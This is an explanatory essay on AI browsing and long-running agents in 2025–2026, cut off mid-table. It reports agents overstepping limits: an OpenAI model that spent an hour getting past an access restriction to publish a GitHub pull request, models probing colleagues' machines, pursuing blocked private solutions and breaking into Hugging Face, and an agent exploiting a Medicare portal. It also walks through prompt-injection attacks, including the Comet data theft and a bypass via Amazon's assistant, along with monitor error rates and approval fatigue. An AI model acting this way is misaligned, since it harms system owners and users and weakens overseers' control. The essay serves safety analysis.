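Most failures didn't come from clicking the wrong thing. In one task, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase order while the manager keeps sending messages. One message allows a camera that the rules had excluded. Another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once produces an order that follows the old rules. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing mistakes.

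In about a third of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 responded to obstacles by bypassing the interface that a user would see.

### What the products promise

Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September on Kazlauskas's comparison of 45 agents. Most of the scores are based on vendors' descriptions of their products, although the headline suggests that the agents were tested on real tasks. Kazlauskas's employer, the web-data company Decodo, gave each agent 0, 1 or 2 points for each of ten abilities, depending on how clearly the vendor described it. Decodo then deducted points where its own tests contradicted the vendor's claims.

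This produces some odd rankings. Fellou got stuck on complex layouts, repeated the same steps and couldn't solve CAPTCHAs. It lost two points but still tied for third, with 17 out of 20. Devin, a coding agent, completed two of ten tasks.

The report is more informative about what vendors are willing to promise. Completing a purchase had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2, and only six tools clearly offered it. Of those six, only Nova Act and ChatGPT's desktop app had a documented pause for the user's approval. Of the 35 tools that clearly offered to carry out multi-step tasks, 18 had no documented pause before an irreversible action. The same was true of seven of the 17 tools that could run while the user was away. A tool may pause even if its documentation doesn't mention it, but a buyer can't know that in advance.

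### What people hand over

UA.News describes ShellBench, a test that draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. Its tasks involve emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, so people seem to want agents largely for personal administration, though the tasks don't show how common each use is. Another test, Odysseys, has 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing sessions, and the best agent tested completed 44.5% of them perfectly, according to NameOcean's *Web Agents Just Met Their Match*. These sessions show what people do on the web themselves, which may differ from what they would trust an agent to do.

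Many people are cautious about that. Mozilla surveyed 1,000 people in the US and 400 Firefox users in May 2024, and 60% were comfortable using generative AI only for low-stakes matters or subjects they knew well enough to check. The Star's *AI browsers aren’t smart enough yet to take over the Internet* (2025), which reported the result, also quotes an interviewee who said people still used Google search for shopping and travel because they wanted to compare options before buying. The survey predates nearly all of these products and asked about generative AI in general.

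### Mistakes that stay made

The caution makes sense for purchases because someone who finds the wrong dates on a non-refundable booking can't get their money back, while a reader who finds a mistake in a research report can correct it or ask for another report.

Suppose an agent completes nine out of ten bookings correctly, and each correct one saves the user time worth $5. The user gains $45 over ten bookings, so a single mistake that costs more than $45 leaves them worse off. If the agent asks for approval before paying, and the user catches eight out of ten mistakes, the break-even cost of a mistake rises to $225, ignoring the time spent checking, but a wrong international flight can easily cost more.

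The agents in ShellBench were less reliable than this. They failed in more than a third of all attempts, and even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In a task about household bills, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of cases. About 10% of attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.

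Requiring approval at the payment page also doesn't prevent irreversible actions that don't involve money. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a student's healthcare project and upload it to a code-sharing site. It read a file containing a secret access key, used the file to understand how the program ran, and uploaded the file with the rest of the project. The agent got full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check found the key. On a real public site, deleting the file afterwards would not help if someone had already copied it.

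## 2025 to 2026: hostile web pages and private data

The agent that published a secret access key did so by mistake, but an attacker can also write a web page that makes an agent hand over such data or otherwise act against its user. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in content the agent reads, with the aim of replacing the user's instructions. OpenAI concedes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Defences improved a lot in 2026, though the best results come from a company testing its own products.

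### Why an agent may obey a web page

The harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the latest page into a single text. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to treat its contents as untrusted, but the model may still act on a sentence from the page as if the user had written it. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably weigh instructions by their source.

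The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally strict separation between instructions and other text.

An agent has to follow many of the instructions it finds on websites, such as "choose your dates before selecting a room", so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. It has to judge which ones serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to.

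An attacker doesn't need to own a website. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that agents also read emails, documents and code repositories. Their group includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes. Google found that malicious content in public web archives rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*, but a percentage rise doesn't show how common such content is.

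### What an attacker needs to steal data

Willison argues that an agent puts its user's data at risk when it reads content that an attacker could have written, has access to private data, and can send information out.

Perplexity's Comet browser had all three. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Comet that researchers at Brave, a competing browser maker, demonstrated in July 2025. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and one comment on the page contained instructions for the agent. Comet gave its model the page's text without separating it from the user's request. Without any further action from the user, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, found a one-time login code in their Gmail, and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

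This theft needed all three conditions. Without the comment, the agent would have had no reason to open Gmail. If the user had been signed out of their accounts, the agent would have found nothing there. If it had been unable to send data, the code would have stayed in the browser. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but this didn't prevent the theft because the agent used each site as the signed-in user.

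Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas.

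An agent can send data out just by opening a web address, because the address can contain data that the site's owner then receives. An agent that only reads the web can therefore leak a password that its user included in a question.

Other harms require fewer conditions. A hostile page can make a research agent recommend the wrong product even when no private data is involved. An attack can also misuse an account without having to steal anything from it. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported in August 2026 that when the security firm Zenity asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, hidden instructions on the sign-up page made it message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts.

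### Deep research before and after its safeguards

OpenAI tested deep research against five kinds of attack meant to change the final answer. The table shows how often they succeeded before and after OpenAI added safeguards.

| What the attacker wanted in the answer | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "hacked" | 4.04% of 198 | 0% of 197 | 9.38% of 32 | 0% of 39 |
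| A phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% of 192 | 0% of 196 | 10.71% of 28 | 0% of 32 |
| A random location | 3.50% of 200 | 0.51% of 197 | 18.52% of 27 | 2.63% of 38 |
| An advertisement for a website | 3.05% of 197 | 0% of 197 | 5.41% of 37 | 0% of 35 |
| An irrelevant translation | 1.51% of 199 | 0% of 198 | 13.51% of 37 | 0% of 37 |

Before the safeguards, about 11% of the attacks that used images succeeded, compared with 3% of the text attacks. Afterwards, one attack of each type still worked.

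Zero successes in 197 samples doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁹⁷. This equals 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/197) ≈ 0.015

If the true rate were 1.5%, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in 20, so 1.5% is the usual 95% upper bound. The image tests were smaller and support weaker conclusions. By the same standard, one success in 38 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

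These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones OpenAI tried. None of the five was an attempt to extract private data, and OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced.

Even a low attack success rate matters if an agent encounters many attacks. If each hostile page has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Few people will send an agent to 100 hostile pages, but a popular browser's agent could encounter that many across all its users.

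The calculation assumes that attacks are independent, but real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The model probably stopped some attacks almost every time and often failed to stop others. Repeated attempts are therefore less effective than the calculation suggests, but they still succeed far more often than a single attempt, which is one reason to agree with Willison that a product that stops 95% of attacks isn't good enough.

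### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI did this for deep research, and later used reinforcement learning to train a second model to attack the Atlas agent. This attacker proposes hostile content, and a simulator predicts how the agent would respond. The attacker reads the agent's predicted reasoning and actions, revises the content and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

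In one of these tests, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. In December 2025, OpenAI released an updated model trained against such attacks.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full chain of thought. But the training uses a lot of computation and has to continue as attackers adapt. It also teaches the model to resist only attacks that OpenAI has found or ones similar enough to them. A model that becomes too suspicious could ignore ordinary instructions on websites.

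### Limits on sites and addresses

A developer can also limit what the agent can do after an attack has fooled it. Deep research can't construct arbitrary web addresses, so it can't put a user's password into one. Chrome similarly checks the addresses its agent generates and allows only known, public ones, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

This kind of rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it blocks some useful actions. An agent may be unable to open a private document or a page whose address it has correctly worked out. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the Comet theft by itself, because the data left through a comment on Reddit, a well-known public site.

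Chrome's design therefore limits which sites the agent can use for each task. One list contains sites it may read, and another contains sites where it may also click and type. For instance, to book a hotel in Paris, the agent might read a review site and act on a travel site, but have no access to the user's email. A hostile review could still make the agent choose a bad hotel, but couldn't make it search the inbox.

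The lists have to match the task. If the booking site emails a confirmation code, the agent can't finish without access to the inbox, and that access brings back some of the risk. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, admits that the right balance is hard to find at first. The initial version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act, and Google planned to adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction.

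OpenAI recommends that users run Atlas's agent while logged out whenever the task doesn't require an account. This keeps most private data out of the agent's reach, but also prevents it from doing many of the tasks people want it for.

### A second model that checks each action

In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each action that the main model proposes and can reject it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page, so hostile text can't reach it directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent tries to access their bank account, the critic should detect that this doesn't fit the request.

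The critic is protected because it sees less, but this also makes some attacks harder for it to notice. For example, if a false review persuades the agent to buy a poor T-shirt, the purchase still fits the request. Chrome also runs a classifier that looks for injected instructions on each page, but Parker concedes that it can't catch everything.

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar check in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results the agent has read. This prevents a fooled agent from arguing that a dangerous action is safe. A fast filter examines each action, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews the ones it flags.

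| | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had allowed missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage greatly reduces how often the system blocks harmless actions, but it also lets through about three times as many data leaks. With both stages, the system blocks one in every 250 harmless actions on average. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, in which an agent had exceeded its instructions without any attacker. In the cases it missed, the checker usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

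### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic published much more detailed browser tests with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. They covered 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts each. The safeguarded version used auto mode, which scans what the agent reads for injected instructions and separately checks what the agent is about to do. The figures below are for models using extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
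|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the model's role. The article explains that the zero attack success rate depends on auto mode. Auto mode also reduced Opus 4.8's rate almost to zero, although attackers had succeeded in most scenarios without it. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the software around the model. According to VentureBeat, developers who used Opus 4.8 directly in their own programs didn't get its browser safeguards.

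Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. Opus 5 did slightly worse when it controlled a computer through screenshots, where attackers succeeded in one of 14 scenarios even with a safeguard that scanned what the model read. These are still strong results, because the tests give attackers more attempts and information than they would usually have in practice.

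Comparing companies is difficult because some publish few or no results. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connections to other services, and that Google published no success rate for Gemini 3. Anthropic's own report compares models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. In that test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

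Outside researchers at Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. They judged Atlas the best protected of those they tested, but still got past its defences. Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January 2026, and OpenAI strengthened Atlas afterwards, so the attacks may not work on the current version. The findings don't measure how often attacks succeed, but they show that real products had weaknesses that a company's own tests could miss.

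### Does asking the user keep them in charge?

The last defence is for the agent to ask the user before it does something important. Chrome's agent must ask before it opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, whether or not it notices a risk. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", which leaves more room for error. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that Google's auto browse also asks before posting on social media.

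A rule that applies to an agent's own clicks may not cover what it asks another agent to do. When Zenity's researchers tried to make Atlas buy a tablet from a signed-in Amazon account, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete the order, and the assistant did so.

Confirmation also works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the proposed actions are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command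 had no real effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that people had approved. It allowed only six that people had rejected.

This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The exact figure may not apply to shopping, because the testers had no real data or money at risk and a request to spend $400 on a hotel is less routine than a request to run another command. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic check was better. But even if shoppers caught dangerous requests three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

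In the earlier booking example, a user who caught 80% of mistakes raised the break-even cost of a mistake from $45 to $225, but catching only 13.6% raises it to about $52.

People do look more closely at some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. This is partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that a few substantial questions may work better than many small ones. Frequent questions also lead people to turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either skipped permission checks entirely or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

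Even a careful user can approve a bad action, because the confirmation shows what the agent is about to do but not necessarily why. If a hostile page has misled the agent into identifying a certain shop as the cheapest, the user sees an ordinary order for the right product and would have to repeat some of the research to discover the problem.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence supports replacing dozens of routine approval requests with an automatic check, but not removing the request for confirmation before a large payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

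### Assembling facts about a private person

A research agent can also harm someone who isn't using it, even without a hostile page. Suppose an employer lists its staff online, a running club publishes its results, and a school newsletter thanks parents by name. Each page reveals little, but a stranger who combines them may learn where a woman works, which school her children attend and where she runs on Saturday mornings. A determined person could always collect these facts, but deep research makes it much quicker.

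Defences against prompt injection don't help when a user asks for someone's private information, because the agent is following its user's instructions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, for example for a private person's home address, even when the information is already online. For deep research, OpenAI also updated its rules on personal data, created new training examples, added a blocklist outside the model and monitored use for abuse.

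OpenAI tested whether deep research followed these rules with 200 computer-generated prompts and 55 written by people. Even if it passed all 55, it could still fail on up to about 5% of similar prompts. A user can also split a search into requests that look harmless, asking first about the company's staff, then the running club, and later the school. Refusing every question about a named person would prevent this, but also stop people from checking a builder's qualifications or finding a scientist's papers.

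Making the agent more accurate can increase the risk to privacy. When OpenAI tested deep research on facts about people, the test marked some correct answers as wrong. For example, the model could name a well-known person's children who were missing from the test's outdated answer. That thoroughness would help a biographer, but it could endanger a private person's family.

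## Spring and summer 2026: models that work for hours or days

The safeguards described so far mostly check one page or one action at a time, which suits an agent that books a hotel in a few dozen steps. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused their access after the model got around the company's restrictions. Meanwhile, the evaluation group METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models.

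### What a time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that it expects an agent to complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form:

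P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a β of about 0.59, and extrapolating the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But a user who wants to delegate a payment cares far more about the horizon at these high success rates than at 50%.

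A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps only with that last group.

An agent's horizon is different from the time it can keep running, though people often confuse the two. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, but they can also run for much longer than their horizon. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, at a little over five hours.

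### From one hour to "at least 16"

The first three rows below come from an update that METR (2026) published in January. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so these figures may differ slightly from its later ones. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

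| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings. METR tested the early Mythos Preview in March 2026, about 13 months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the length doubled about every three months. If the true value for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, the doubling time was about four months, and if it was 55 hours, a little over two. All of these are shorter than the seven-month doubling time that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found for the period since 2019.

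METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and few of its tasks were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it.

Outside researchers have since checked the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 16 hours could be about 7 or 37 hours.

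Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI agents, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but it has little bearing on the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

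### Software tasks and other work

METR's suite does not test web browsing. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, completed less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 computer tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has stricter scoring, but the gap between this result and the 12-hour horizon is still large.

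Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. For example, none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and in very few does a mistake have serious consequences, as it can with a non-refundable booking. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. But a model that goes from one-hour to five-hour tasks has become better at long tasks, even if they are tidier than most real work.

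OpenAI has published figures for its own research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose between March and October as follows:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents were still failing on slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He is right that "16 hours" does not mean two days of an employee's work. But the table also shows success rates at least doubling in seven months, so slow progress doesn't explain the gap.

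METR updated its tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, reports that models kept improving on tasks that software can check. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

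### A result posted in the wrong place

A long task gives an agent more time to find a solution, but also to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that did both. In May, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

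In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub as a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour trying to get past a restriction on outside access, then opened a pull request that anyone could read. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

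This closely resembles prompt injection, except that whoever wrote the benchmark's instructions meant no harm. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model lost track of the Slack instruction or gave more weight to the other one.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came across the improvement while another company was testing the model on the same benchmark. This leak helped a public contest, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a customer's data.

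Developers running a 30-minute test would have concluded that this model respected the restriction. Earlier models passed such tests partly because they gave up easily, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent successor would behave.

### Judging the whole trajectory

OpenAI's main conclusion was that developers can't judge a long-running model one action at a time. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

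Suppose a manager asks an agent for a chart of salaries by department. The agent could take these steps:

1. It opens the payroll file, which it needs for the task.
2. It copies the figures into a new document called "chart data".
3. It finds a free website that draws charts.
4. It uploads "chart data" to that website.

A checker that examines only the fourth step will find an agent uploading chart data to a charting site. It needs the first two steps as well to recognise that the upload leaks everyone's salaries. In the notation used earlier, a step-by-step check tests whether the action aₜ is allowed, while a trajectory monitor assesses where the whole sequence a₁, a₂, … aₜ is heading. The same problem arises when a search for a private person's details is split into harmless-looking requests.

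In OpenAI's own example, it had asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, but it kept trying. The example only partly fits the argument, because a person who understood the first attempt would have objected immediately. It better supports OpenAI's other point, that a persistent model can learn what an approval system misses.

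Long runs also make false alarms more of a problem. Anthropic's two-stage check for Claude Code wrongly blocked about one harmless action in 250. At that rate, a run of 1,000 harmless actions would have about four needless interruptions on average, and a 98% chance of at least one. A monitor that checks the whole trajectory could interrupt less often, because earlier steps can show that an odd-looking action is harmless.

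An agent's purpose is clearest once it has finished, but by then the pull request is public, so the monitor has to predict the outcome from an incomplete record. The earlier the monitor steps in, the more often it will be wrong. It would have had an hour of warning signs in the GitHub case, but only seconds in the case of the salary upload.

### Four changes and a replay

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring it.

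OpenAI first turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, and reports that improving the model on these led to safer behaviour in actual use. It later built an evaluation from a more serious failure, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. This evaluation gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one known kind of failure, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds, which caused the problems described here.

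OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A user may say "post only to Slack" once, at the start, and the agent may then read and write for many hours before it has anything to post. OpenAI trained the model to remember better and reports that it then kept to its users' wishes for longer, but gives no figures for how often the model forgot instructions before or after this training.

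The third change was a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to see what the model had done in a long session and when the monitor had stepped in.

These last two changes leave the final decision with a person, so approval fatigue remains a risk. People may pay more attention to a pause with a stated concern than to a routine request, but probably not for long if most pauses are false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

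To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

This supports the claim that the new system was better than the old one on problems OpenAI already knew about, but it doesn't show how much better. OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor the share of actions caught, and it made the severity judgments itself. In some replays, the model may also not have tried the same thing again, because it acts partly at random and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation perfectly.

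In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model went looking through other machines and tried without success to enter some that belonged to other employees, with no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Both had minor results, but OpenAI says monitors should judge a trajectory by what the model attempted, and by that standard the second looks considerably worse.

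### Finding failures through use

OpenAI concludes from the episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore favours releasing a model to a few users, watching closely, and pausing or withdrawing it when something goes wrong.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one run out of 1,000. A developer who tests it 100 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing the problem:

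1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If staff then use the model 5,000 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 99.3%. Real users also bring tasks that no tester thought of, and they let the model run longer.

The same calculation also supports an objection, because those 5,000 runs would produce about five failures, each during somebody's real work. That may be acceptable when the failure is a messy file on a company computer. It is a bad way to discover a danger when one failure is enough to cause serious harm, because the developer finds out only after the harm has happened. The WebGPT paper holds that the burden of proving safety grows with a model's abilities. By that standard, a more capable and more persistent model needs stronger evidence of safety before anyone uses it, even in a small group.

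OpenAI's account suggests that the number of users is the wrong thing to limit, or at least not the only thing. Few people had access to this model, and the company was monitoring it, but the pull request still became public within about an hour of the model's first attempt. It came from an internal evaluation, which is supposed to happen before a model is put to use. Running the model as a test rather than a deployment didn't prevent public effects, because the model could still find a way to reach a real website.

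Limited use worked in one respect, because OpenAI noticed the failures, stopped, and changed the model before giving it to more people. By 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This evidence is encouraging but covers a short period and a small group. The approach also depends on a company being willing to stop each time. OpenAI did so again in September, when it paused training of its most capable models.

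### A chain of thought that reveals less

When the model sought other systems' private solutions, it openly described what it was doing in its chain of thought and in its comments to the user. A monitor reading that text could easily have worked out the model's purpose. Much of the case for judging whole trajectories rests on this kind of evidence, because actions alone often fit several explanations.

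A newer model's chain of thought may be a less useful guide to what the model is doing and why. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

One possible reason is that a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies METR's measure to tasks Astra must solve without a chain of thought. It puts the 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using only maths problems. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

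The estimate is rough because Astra scored near the top of the scale. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left few problems hard enough to show its limit. The results also do not show that Astra conceals anything. A model that can solve a puzzle without writing out its reasoning may still write out its plans during a long task, and a task that takes a person days will probably still require some written reasoning.

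But a long task consists of many decisions, and the troubling ones can be very small. A person would need only a few seconds, far less than 15 minutes, to decide to follow a benchmark's instructions instead of the user's. A model like Astra could make that choice without writing about it. The monitor would still detect the attempts to get past the restriction, but would have to infer from those alone that the model was trying to reach GitHub.

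## June to September 2026: unapproved actions on real systems

The long-running model's GitHub post revealed a result in a public contest. During the same months, other agents accessed systems without their owners' permission. Some were doing ordinary research tasks. Others were taking security tests in which developers had told them to break into a target, but not into the real systems they reached. Most of the cases became public between July and September 2026, often months after they happened.

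### A question about medical spending

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then tried a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent exploited a flaw in the public interface to get in.

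The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken passwords or deleted anything. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a company spokesperson describes the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact relatively minor.

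The break-in took about an hour. The table shows how long news of it took to spread. Dates are given in Australian time, which puts the break-in on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
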